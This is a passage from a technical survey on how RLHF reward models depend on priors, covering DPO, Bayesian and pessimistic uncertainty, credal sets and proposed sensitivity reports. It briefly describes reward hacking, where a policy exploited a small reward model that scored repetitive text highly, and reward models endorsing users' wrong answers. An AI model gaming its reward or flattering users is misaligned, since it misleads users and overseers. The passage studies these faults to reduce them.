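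Language models can also keep their values for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary reward models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to make copies of Llama favour, to varying degrees, the typical answers of Democrats or Republicans to survey questions. They then trained the copies further on an even mixture of both parties' answers. When this further training used DPO, each copy stayed close to its initial preference, even though the test questions were rewordings of the training questions. Repeating the supervised training on an even mixture removed the preference.

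The DPO formula predicts this. Suppose that answers $a$ and $b$ each win half of their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then puts their reward gap at zero, and since DPO measures reward relative to the reference model,

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

A language model that was nine times as likely to give $a$ as the other answer before DPO will still be so afterwards, however many balanced comparisons it is trained on, whereas an explicit reward model would learn to score the two answers equally. A preference that persists under DPO is therefore weak evidence about explicit reward models, and the matched training runs are more informative.

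### Questions with right answers

The results on agency and communion don't show which reward model is right, because nobody knows how "love" and "freedom" ought to rank. Christian and colleagues looked for a human standard on EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average Kendall correlation between the users' ranking and a reward model's was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. The users ranked "Universe" first, while half of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. But the users' ranking isn't a standard of correctness either, because they volunteered, probably don't represent people in general, and saw pictures.

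In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for familiar faults, using questions with known answers. Three came from the same Skywork training pipeline but had different base models. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base as one of the Skywork models.

| Developer and base model | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is wordy | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
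|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 7.5 points | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 13.9 points | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 11.8 points | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 25.0 points | 0.27 |

The first column covers only the questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so the set differs slightly between models. The second column uses school maths problems, where the model had to rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. In the third, the model chose a low, medium or high confidence label for an answer, and a higher correlation is better.

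The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ on all three measures, so the base model still matters even with Skywork's very large preference dataset. On the first two measures, however, the two Llama-based models differ much more from each other than the two Skywork models do, so the developer's data and training methods seem to have mattered more than the choice between Llama and Qwen. The confidence labels are the only measure that differs more between base models than between developers. With one reward model per combination, some of these differences could be due to chance.

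Fein and colleagues also tested whether the rewards for full-length answers were linked to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they correlated the reward with how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, although each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. For most of the language models, relative probability therefore explains little of how a reward model ranks ordinary answers, even though it matched the direction of the reward models' preferences between "Love" and "Freedom".

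## Whether uncertainty estimates and cautious optimisation remove the dependence

The existing comparisons can't show whether a Llama-based or a Gemma-based reward model ranks "love" and "freedom" correctly, but a developer may not need to know. The reward model could report an error bar with each score, and training could subtract a penalty from scores with wide error bars. A chatbot would then gain little from answers that score highly only because of the prior. This approach, called pessimism, doesn't require the reward model to score unfamiliar answers correctly, as long as its error bars for them are wide enough.

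### When pessimism provably helps

Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This can badly overrate an answer that people rarely compared. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins because someone misclicked, no other comparison lowers its score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem for a learner choosing between several actions. A poor action with few samples can look best by luck, even if there is plenty of data on a good one.

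Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism can fix this. They assume a linear reward $\theta^\top\phi$ with known features $\phi$ and true weights of length at most $B$. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all the weights that are close enough to $\hat\theta$ to remain plausible given the comparisons.
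3. Give each policy the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set assign to it, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

In a problem constructed with four actions, the policy based on the estimate $\hat\theta$ alone falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. With $n$ comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

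The general guarantee comes with a coverage condition. Let $\phi^*$ be the average features of the best policy's answers, $\phi_0$ the features of some reference answer, and $\Sigma$ the average of $d_i d_i^\top$ over the compared pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi^*-\phi_0)\big\|.$$

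Here $m$ is the number of features, $\lambda$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses, $\gamma$ depends on $B$ and the size of the features, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The last factor measures coverage. It stays moderate if the compared pairs vary enough in the direction from $\phi_0$ to $\phi^*$, and the bound then shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

Suppose that $\phi^*-\phi_0$ has a part $u$ outside the queried region. Since $\Sigma u = 0$, the coverage factor is at least $\|u\|/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The square root is at least $B\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the bound is at least $C B\|u\|$ for every $\lambda$ and $n$. More comparisons of the same kinds can't bring it below that value.

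Zhu and colleagues add that the guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. Pessimism therefore finds a policy about as good as any whose answers the comparisons cover well, but the guarantee does not show whether much better answers exist outside the queried region.

A neural reward model has no simple confidence set, so developers can't apply the method directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model acts as a substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also links its regulariser to pessimism, assuming that the reward is linear and that the preference data resemble the language model's answers before reinforcement learning. But penalising distance from the reference model shifts some of the prior dependence to that model. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the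 reference model gave them, so its training determines which one the chatbot favours.

### Bayesian reward models for language models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested the idea using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on those labels. The smaller model's scores could be badly wrong. In one reinforcement learning run, it gave 7.1 to a text full of phrases like "quality and quality", while the larger model gave the same text −0.9.

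One study put a Gaussian prior on the small set of weights that low-rank adaptation adds to a small reward model, and used the Laplace approximation to get an error bar for each score. A language model then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. Without a penalty for uncertainty, a judge's rating of the chosen answers eventually fell as the samples grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation from each score gave considerably better results.

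The same language model wrote both these answers and the training answers. The experiment therefore supports using the penalty on rare answers of a familiar kind, where a learned reward needs protection from errors that happen to raise an answer's score. It doesn't test the penalty on unfamiliar kinds of answer, such as computer programs scored by a reward model trained on short factual answers.

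Later methods differ in where the uncertainty comes from. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a mean and a spread for each answer, and measures uncertainty relative to the reward distributions of the chatbot's recent answers, so the basis for comparison changes as the chatbot does. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward model itself.

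*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards from non-negative hidden factors and assumes that only a few of them matter. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward model's errors and better robustness to unfamiliar data. If these gains come from assuming that few factors matter, they are evidence that the prior is better, but the reward still depends on it.

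The prior is explicit in Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model reads example comparisons along with the prompt, and more examples raised its accuracy on a benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. It represents the probability that one answer beats another by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Training pulls this distribution towards a prior, $\text{Beta}(\alpha_0, \beta_0)$. If the pull has weight $\omega$, the best-fitting probability for the answer that won a training comparison is

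$$\frac{\alpha_0 + 1/\omega}{\alpha_0+\beta_0+1/\omega}.$$

At a weight of 1, the uniform prior $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ gives the winning answer 67%, while $\text{Beta}(1,3)$ gives it 40% and so favours the losing answer. Hong and colleagues chose the uniform prior because the data for a more informative one are hard to collect. They also started from models that had only been pretrained, to avoid preferences picked up in later training. But pretrained models aren't neutral either, as the log-probabilities of Llama and Gemma for words of agency and communion showed.

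A guarantee with no explicit prior over rewards would be more convincing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides one using conformal prediction, which sets the width of the error bars from held-out answers with known rewards. If a new answer is exchangeable with these, meaning that their order carries no information, a 90% interval contains its reward at least 90% of the time. The paper reports better calibration and better chatbots on three preference datasets.

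The exchangeability assumption can fail because reinforcement learning changes the answers that the chatbot writes. The basic guarantee also holds only on average over all answers, so a 90% interval could miss the true reward of every computer program if programs made up only 5% of the answers. Pan and colleagues prove a version for individual answers, but it assumes that the model learns the true distribution of rewards, which comparisons can't ensure outside the queried region.

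### The prior determines the penalty too

In an unqueried direction, the data determine neither the score nor its error bar. The two-feature example shows what a penalty does in that case.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty from a worst case. Let $p$ be the reward model's distribution for the reward of one answer. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays a cost for the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

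$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this effective reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For simplicity, they set $\beta$ equal to $\kappa$, the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference model in the earlier formula for the best policy. The formula with $\beta$ also covers the common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. A very large $\beta$ gives their average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average is exact if the scores are Gaussian.

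In the two-feature example, answer A scores 2 with no uncertainty. Answer B's score has mean $1.6+2\rho$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the assumed correlation between caring about accuracy and caring about politeness.

| Prior correlation $\rho$ | Mean score of B | Variance | Effective score of B, $\beta=1$ | Effective score of B, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.225 | −0.15 |
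| 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 2.225 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 2.84 |

At a correlation of 0.5, B still beats A when $\beta$ is 1 but loses when $\beta$ is 0.5. At 0.8, B wins even with the heavier penalty. The penalty raises the correlation at which the ranking flips from 0.2 to 0.41 for $\beta=1$ and to 0.55 for $\beta=0.5$. A developer with no grounds for choosing between correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 now gets the same ranking from either, but when $\beta$ is 0.5, the ranking now depends on whether they choose 0.5 or 0.6.

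A stronger correlation raises B's expected score and also shrinks the penalty, because under the prior, evidence about accuracy is also evidence about politeness, which narrows the error bar. At a correlation of 1 the penalty disappears, even though nobody has compared two answers that differ in politeness. The pessimistic penalty depends on how uncertain the prior is, so it helps least when the prior is confident and wrong. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the effective reward is only as informative as the posterior it is computed from.

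A severe enough penalty can settle the ranking. For A to rank first at every correlation up to 0.8, $\beta$ must be below 0.15. B then ranks below A even if people value politeness highly.

The comparisons also don't determine whether to be cautious at all. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic reward, $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$, from a Bayesian argument without an adversary. With $\rho=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, B scores 0.6 under the pessimistic formula and 2.6 under the optimistic one. Choosing the pessimistic formula means judging that overrating an unfamiliar answer is worse than missing a good one.

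The penalty also depends on the reference answer, the $\phi_0$ in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues. The calculation above implicitly used a reference with no politeness, which made polite B the uncertain answer. If the reference instead has an accuracy of 0 and a politeness of 1, then relative to the reference, B scores 1.6 with no uncertainty, while A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 at $\rho=0$. With $\beta=0.5$, A's effective score is 1, so B scores higher.

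Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference. This is sensible, but pessimism then favours polite answers if all the compared answers were polite, and blunt answers if all of them were blunt, even though nobody has expressed a preference about politeness in either case.

### Error bars in neural networks

With a Gaussian process, the kernel determines the error bars. In the earlier example with behaviours on a line, the linear kernel predicted a gain of 2 from behaviour 1 to behaviour 3 with no uncertainty, while the squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 3 predicted a gain of 1.30 with a variance of about 2. With $\beta=0.5$, the effective gain is 2 under the linear kernel and −0.7 under the squared exponential, so a cautious learner would choose behaviour 3 only with the linear kernel.

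A network's architecture has a similar effect. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) used the exact correspondence between very wide networks and Gaussian processes to calculate error bars without approximation. The squared exponential kernel gave wide error bars away from the data, but the kernels of common architectures gave error bars that didn't follow where the data were. Small networks gave consistent results. Their earlier *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) used training points arranged in two concentric rings. Only the squared exponential kernel, and not the ReLU networks, gave uncertainty that could flag the empty centre and the gap between the rings.

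D'Angelo and Henning explain why Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee wide error bars. Suppose a learner considers only two functions that differ everywhere. Data from a small region can rule out one of them, after which the learner is certain about every input, however distant. They also argue that there is a trade-off between generalising well and being uncertain far from the data, because a prior that relates distant inputs to the data also reduces the uncertainty about them.

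If the learner averages over wide error bars, weights that the training data never constrained can spoil the average, as the corner pixels showed. Izmailov and colleagues also added random noise along the directions in which handwritten digits vary least. The noise made the Bayesian average much worse but barely affected the single best-fitting network.

An ensemble of ten ordinary networks also remained accurate, scoring above 90% on digits with added fog or altered brightness, while a Bayesian network with one common prior did no better than guessing. Regularisation had pushed the unconstrained weights towards zero in each of the ten networks. This protects accuracy, but it would make an ensemble a poor source of warnings. If all the members ignore a feature that never varied in training, their predictions don't diverge when it changes, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

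*RewardUQ* trains ensembles of small networks and pulls each member's weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. If every training answer has the value zero along some direction, the spread of a linear head's weights along that direction across the ensemble is exactly the spread of their starting values. The developer chose that spread before seeing any comparison. With a pull towards zero, the error bar along that direction would be zero.

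Some proposed remedies narrow the error bar and others widen it. The prior proposed by Izmailov and colleagues narrows it by keeping weights on unvarying features close to zero. Even with this prior, Bayesian networks did worse than the single best-fitting network on photographs with altered contrast. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) found that the same prior helped ensembles only slightly and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. In the two-feature example, a prior like this would make the model nearly certain that politeness doesn't matter, so B would score about 1.6 with almost no penalty.

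Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, consider the same situation, where a feature stays fixed in training and varies later, and aim for less confident predictions. Their prior depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, it favours weights that keep the predicted probability for the new input near 50%. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods when the test data differ from the training data.

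Slavutsky and Blei draw small subsamples of the training data to teach a network how inputs might shift. But if every training answer is equally polite, so is every answer in every subsample, and the subsamples can't show what happens when politeness varies. The extra uncertainty then has to come from the form of the prior.

Both priors can fit the same training data, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the feature that never varied in that data is irrelevant, like a corner pixel, or important, like harmfulness.

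### Comparing the methods on reward models

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in language reward models: an ensemble of small networks on frozen embeddings, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, a DPO model with random units switched off, and the Bayesian linear head. It trains them on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests them on RewardBench. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The adapter ensembles and DPO models used starting models of at most 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

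A prediction counts as confident if the error bars of the two answers don't overlap. If $w$ is the share of correct predictions, $c$ the share that are confident and correct, and $e$ the share that are confident and wrong, the main ranking score is

$$\frac{c}{w+0.2(1-w)} - \frac{e}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. The size of the starting model and its earlier training had the largest effect. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. When the starting model was a general-purpose one, the two methods that rely on frozen embeddings did worse than the other two.

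The base model, which is part of the prior in the wide sense, affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates more than the choice of method did. Error bars added to protect against an arbitrary choice of base model therefore depend on that choice.

The study also measures accuracy and calibration only on pairs with known labels. For the two models that the researchers examined most closely, predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds by less than 0.01, although very wide bounds would also pass the test used for bounds. Two reward models could do equally well on the labelled pairs and still give confident, opposite rankings of "love" and "freedom". The study doesn't compare the values behind the scores or train any chatbot with them.

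The overlap rule can also classify a comparison as uncertain when it isn't, because the rule uses a separate error bar for each score. In the earlier example of two equally polite answers, error bars of two standard deviations overlap, even though the more accurate answer is certainly better.

### Acting on a set of priors

All these methods start from one prior. A developer who can't justify any single correlation could keep a range of them and choose the answer whose lowest expected reward across the range is highest. Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of probability distributions used in this way a credal set, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets.

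If the set includes every correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, B's lowest expected score is 0.6, well below A's score of 2, so the rule picks A. Any range that goes below 0.2 leads to the same choice, so the developer no longer has to defend an exact correlation. The range also shows how much the priors disagree, since B's expected score could be anywhere from 1.4 below A's to 0.6 above it, whereas a single prior with $\rho=0$ would give only one figure, 0.4 below.

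With this caution, an answer as polite as B would need an accuracy above 1.5 to beat A, even though people might well enjoy a polite answer with an accuracy of 1. If the set contains every correlation from −1 to 1, the required accuracy rises to 2. If it also includes every possible prior mean for the politeness weight, a polite answer never wins, however accurate it is.

A cautious chatbot may also keep its developer from learning more. If it never writes answers like B, comparisons between its own answers will never show how much people value politeness. Zhu and colleagues suggest doing the reverse when collecting comparisons, by asking people about the pairs whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover worst. A developer can do this and still deploy a cautious chatbot, but only by collecting comparisons between answers that the chatbot would avoid.

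Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learners that act on credal sets over many rounds. In each round, the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true credal set allows for that action, and the learner sees the outcome. They give an efficient algorithm for a linear case. Over $T$ rounds, its total shortfall from the best worst-case strategy grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P equals NP.

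*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related worst-case rule to reinforcement learning, attaching an offset to each probability measure in the set. Its learner is given the reward for each outcome, which is what a reward model has to learn.

A credal set can be a weaker assumption than a single prior, but it is still an assumption. Kosoy and Pathak's hypotheses may leave much of the environment unspecified, but one of them has to be true. In the two-feature example, a developer who believes the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.8 gets a lowest score of 2.2 for B and picks B. One who believes it is between 0 and 0.5 gets a lowest score of 1.6 for B and picks A. The existing comparisons are equally likely under every correlation, so they can neither narrow either range nor favour one over the other.

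## How to measure and report the dependence

A developer can measure the dependence on the prior and report it to users, even though cautious training doesn't remove it. The usual test of a reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons, doesn't measure this dependence because held-out pairs normally leave the same directions unqueried as the training pairs, as the two-feature example showed.

### What accuracy leaves out

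Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. They mainly studied strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models on the original labels. These are the accuracies after training on HelpSteer3, a set of graded human judgements:

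| Base model | Held-out HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 71.9% | 58.4% |

Models trained on Anthropic Helpful reached 72.6% and 71.3% on its own test data, so its labels are more predictable than the last column suggests. Over all 24 combinations of base model, training data and test data, models trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower on average than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. The gap averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On one harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on other datasets did better than those trained on it.

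These drops don't measure prior dependence either. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, preferred answers average 389 and 56, and the labelling rules differ too. Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. The annotators of the two datasets may have wanted different things.

Equally accurate models can also disagree often, as the seed experiments showed. Prior dependence concerns this disagreement, and measuring it requires no labels.

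Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict what training on the scores will produce. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 2026 paper on reward models that write out their verdicts, finds that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily lead to a better chatbot.

### Four measures

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference prior, $\Gamma$ a class of alternatives, and $g(\pi)$ the expected difference between two answers' scores under prior $\pi$, given the comparisons $D$. Statisticians already use versions of the four measures below, but using them together for reward models is only a proposal.

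The range is the distance between the highest and lowest expected difference:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Gamma} g(\pi) - \min_{\pi\in\Gamma} g(\pi).$$

The flip share is the proportion of $N$ chosen pairs whose ranking some alternative reverses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g_i(\pi)\,g_i(\pi_0) < 0 \text{ for some } \pi \in \Gamma\,\big].$$

The flip distance is the smallest change of prior that brings a pair to a tie, given some distance $d$ between priors:

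$$\min\big\{\, d(\pi,\pi_0) : g(\pi)\,g(\pi_0) \le 0 \,\big\}.$$

Contraction is the proportion by which the comparisons reduce the variance of a quantity $q$, such as a weight or a score difference:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}.$$

In the two-feature example, the comparisons fix the weight on accuracy at 2 and never vary politeness. Answer A has accuracy 1 and politeness 0. Answers B and C have politeness 1 and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. The reference prior has a correlation $\rho$ of 0 between the two weights, and in the alternative priors $\rho$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

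| Pair | Score difference at $\rho=0$ | Lowest and highest difference | Ranking flips? | Correlation that gives a tie | Contraction at $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | 0.2 | 4% |
| A over C | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | No | 0.6 | 26% |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.8 | No | None | 100% |

The range is 2 for both A–B and A–C, although only A–B flips. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles it. To correct for scale, Razin and colleagues divide the gap between two rewards by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on the same dataset. This makes models easier to compare, but the standard deviation can itself depend on the prior.

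The flip share here is one in three. It depends heavily on which pairs the developer includes, and adding 97 pairs of equally polite answers would cut it to 1%. It also gives the reversal of a near-tie the same weight as the reversal of a large gap.

The flip distance shows how close a ranking is to reversing, but only if the distance between priors is meaningful. There is no obvious way to compare the size of a correlation of 0.2 with that of a doubled lengthscale, or either of these with a new base model. When a search finds the flip, as in the kernel workflow, it may have missed a smaller change that would also reverse the ranking.

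Contraction is the easiest to misread. With $w_1$ known, the variance of the politeness weight $w_2$ falls from 1 to $1-\rho^2$, so its contraction is $\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 25%, which comes entirely from the assumed correlation because no comparison involved politeness. At −0.5 the contraction is also 25%, but the ranking of A and B is reversed. If $\rho$ is unknown and uniform between −1 and 1, the variance rises from 1 to 2 and the contraction is −100%.

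Measuring the contraction with the weight on accuracy, $w_1$, held fixed solves this. The variance of $w_2$ given $w_1$ is $1-\rho^2$ both before and after the comparisons, so this conditional contraction is zero for every $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1. A developer with a Bayesian reward head can report it for each feature of interest. An ordinary neural reward model has no posterior, so its developer can report only the range and the flip share, both calculated from retrained models.

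### Distances between whole reward functions

The first three measures need a list of decisions, while a distance between reward functions compares them as a whole. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work as a distance, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. This happens when one reward is ten times the other, or when the two differ by potential shaping.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes. It first removes the shaping from each reward:

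$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving $s$ also lowers the average reward $E[R(s,A,S')]$, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $c$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports the distance as $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

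Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising one when the other is correct. This holds only if the transitions used to compute the distance include those that each reward's optimal policy produces. If they include only transitions that people compared, two rewards learned under different priors can have a distance near zero and still disagree everywhere else.

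*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where the values can be inaccurate. This is partly an advantage for measuring prior dependence, because the prior determines those values. But a difference in reward has no consequences if it occurs on a transition that the machine can never make.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's actual transition probabilities. One of their corrections is

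$$C(R)(s,a,s') = E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $V$ is the long-run value of each state under some fixed policy. They divide each corrected reward by its size and then measure the distance. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it limits the worst-case loss from below as well as from above. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, against 0.78 for EPIC.

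Whether STARC or EPIC better measures prior dependence depends on whether the environment will change. The earlier example used a reward of +100 and −100 for two equally likely outcomes of an action. If this is added to another reward, the STARC distance between the original and the sum is zero while the odds stay even, but the EPIC distance is above zero. If the odds may shift in deployment, a developer using STARC has to recalculate the distance with the new odds.

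Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the reward and its opposite. The two estimates were in the right order, so people can still use such estimates to rank alternatives.

A simpler version works for a chatbot, where one answer is a whole episode. Both reward models score the same answers. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt removes that prompt's free constant, and EPIC's correlation formula then compares the results. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that scores for different prompts needn't share a scale. If the training method standardises rewards within each prompt, as the common method GRPO does, the comparison should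 too.

Suppose A, B and C are answers to the same prompt. Their scores at $\rho=0$ are a distance of 0.54 from those at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.17 from those at $\rho=-0.5$. The top answer changes between $\rho=0$ and $\rho=0.5$. If the answers are all equally polite, the distance is zero for every $\rho$, so a distance means little unless the developer also states which answers it was computed on.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows the true reward, researchers can group learned rewards by their distance from one another and place more trust in larger groups, because several methods reached similar results. This reasoning requires the methods to be reasonably independent, but reward models with similar base models are not.

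### How many alternatives to try

Research on predictive multiplicity studies cases where many models are about equally accurate but give different predictions for individual people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines the conflict ratio of a case as the share of these models that give the minority prediction. It defines $\delta$-ambiguity as the share of cases whose conflict ratio is above $\delta$. Both measures apply to reward models if each case is a pair of answers and each prediction is which answer scores higher. With $\delta=0$, the ambiguity is the share of pairs on which at least two models disagree, which is close to the flip share.

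Decision trees can be searched exhaustively, so they can be used to test how many retrained models are needed to find most of the disagreement among good models. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, the search found over 2 million good trees, which disagreed on 52% of cases. Just 500 retrained trees disagreed on 48%.

Varying the models mattered more than training more of them. In an artificial problem where half the cases had no right answer, 200 trees trained on resampled data revealed most of the conflict, while 10,000 trees trained on the same sample missed much of it. A reward model developer should therefore resample the comparisons. But resampling adds no comparisons in directions where humans made none, so the alternative models must also differ in their priors, which for a neural reward model means using different base models.

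In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) used disagreement among fine-tuned language models, together with sensitivity to small changes in the input, to decide which predictions to send to a human. In a paraphrase-detection task, this method missed about 40% of errors with one model, 25% with three and 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement. All 100 started from the same pretrained model, so ten random seeds may be enough, but the experiment doesn't show how many base models to try.

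If a ranking stays the same under a few alternative priors, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the prior. If a share $q$ of all plausible alternatives would reverse the ranking, the chance that a random sample of $k$ includes at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q=0.2$, that chance is 49% for three alternatives and 89% for ten. If none of ten reverses the ranking, $q$ could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The calculation also assumes random sampling, but developers usually have only the few base models that companies have released.

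Frohnapfel and colleagues also advise caution when no conflict appears, because the models tried may be too alike. They point out that the results hold only for the chosen class of models.

### What existing guidelines ask for

Statisticians have published checklists for Bayesian analyses. *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (2017) gives ten points to check and lists sensitivity analysis among its keywords. The newer Bayesian analysis reporting guidelines summarize their advice in a six-step table, which *Clear and reproducible Bayesian statistical reports* recommends to authors and reviewers. Researchers often haven't followed such advice. In one review of 70 epidemiology articles with Bayesian analyses, 33 didn't specify the prior and 66 reported no sensitivity analysis.

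Drug regulators are moving towards firmer expectations about priors, and the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials in January 2026. Ji (2026) reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the agency expects sponsors to justify their designs with explicit success criteria and carefully chosen priors. According to Becaris Publishing, sponsors should also fix the prior in the trial protocol, explain how it influences the conclusions and try other plausible priors. RAPS reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, worried that sponsors might find parts of this too burdensome.

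The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for specific persons as well as overall, though it doesn't mention priors. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios are one way to comply, but their reading of the law concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as those that screen job applications.

Documentation for released reward models usually names the base model, describes the preference data and gives benchmark accuracies, but it doesn't yet routinely include a count of reversals. Some developers, such as Skywork, release reward models trained with the same pipeline on several base models, so outsiders can count the reversals themselves.

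### A proposed report

The proposed form below adapts these guidelines to reward models and is filled in for the two-feature example. No regulator or journal requires it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
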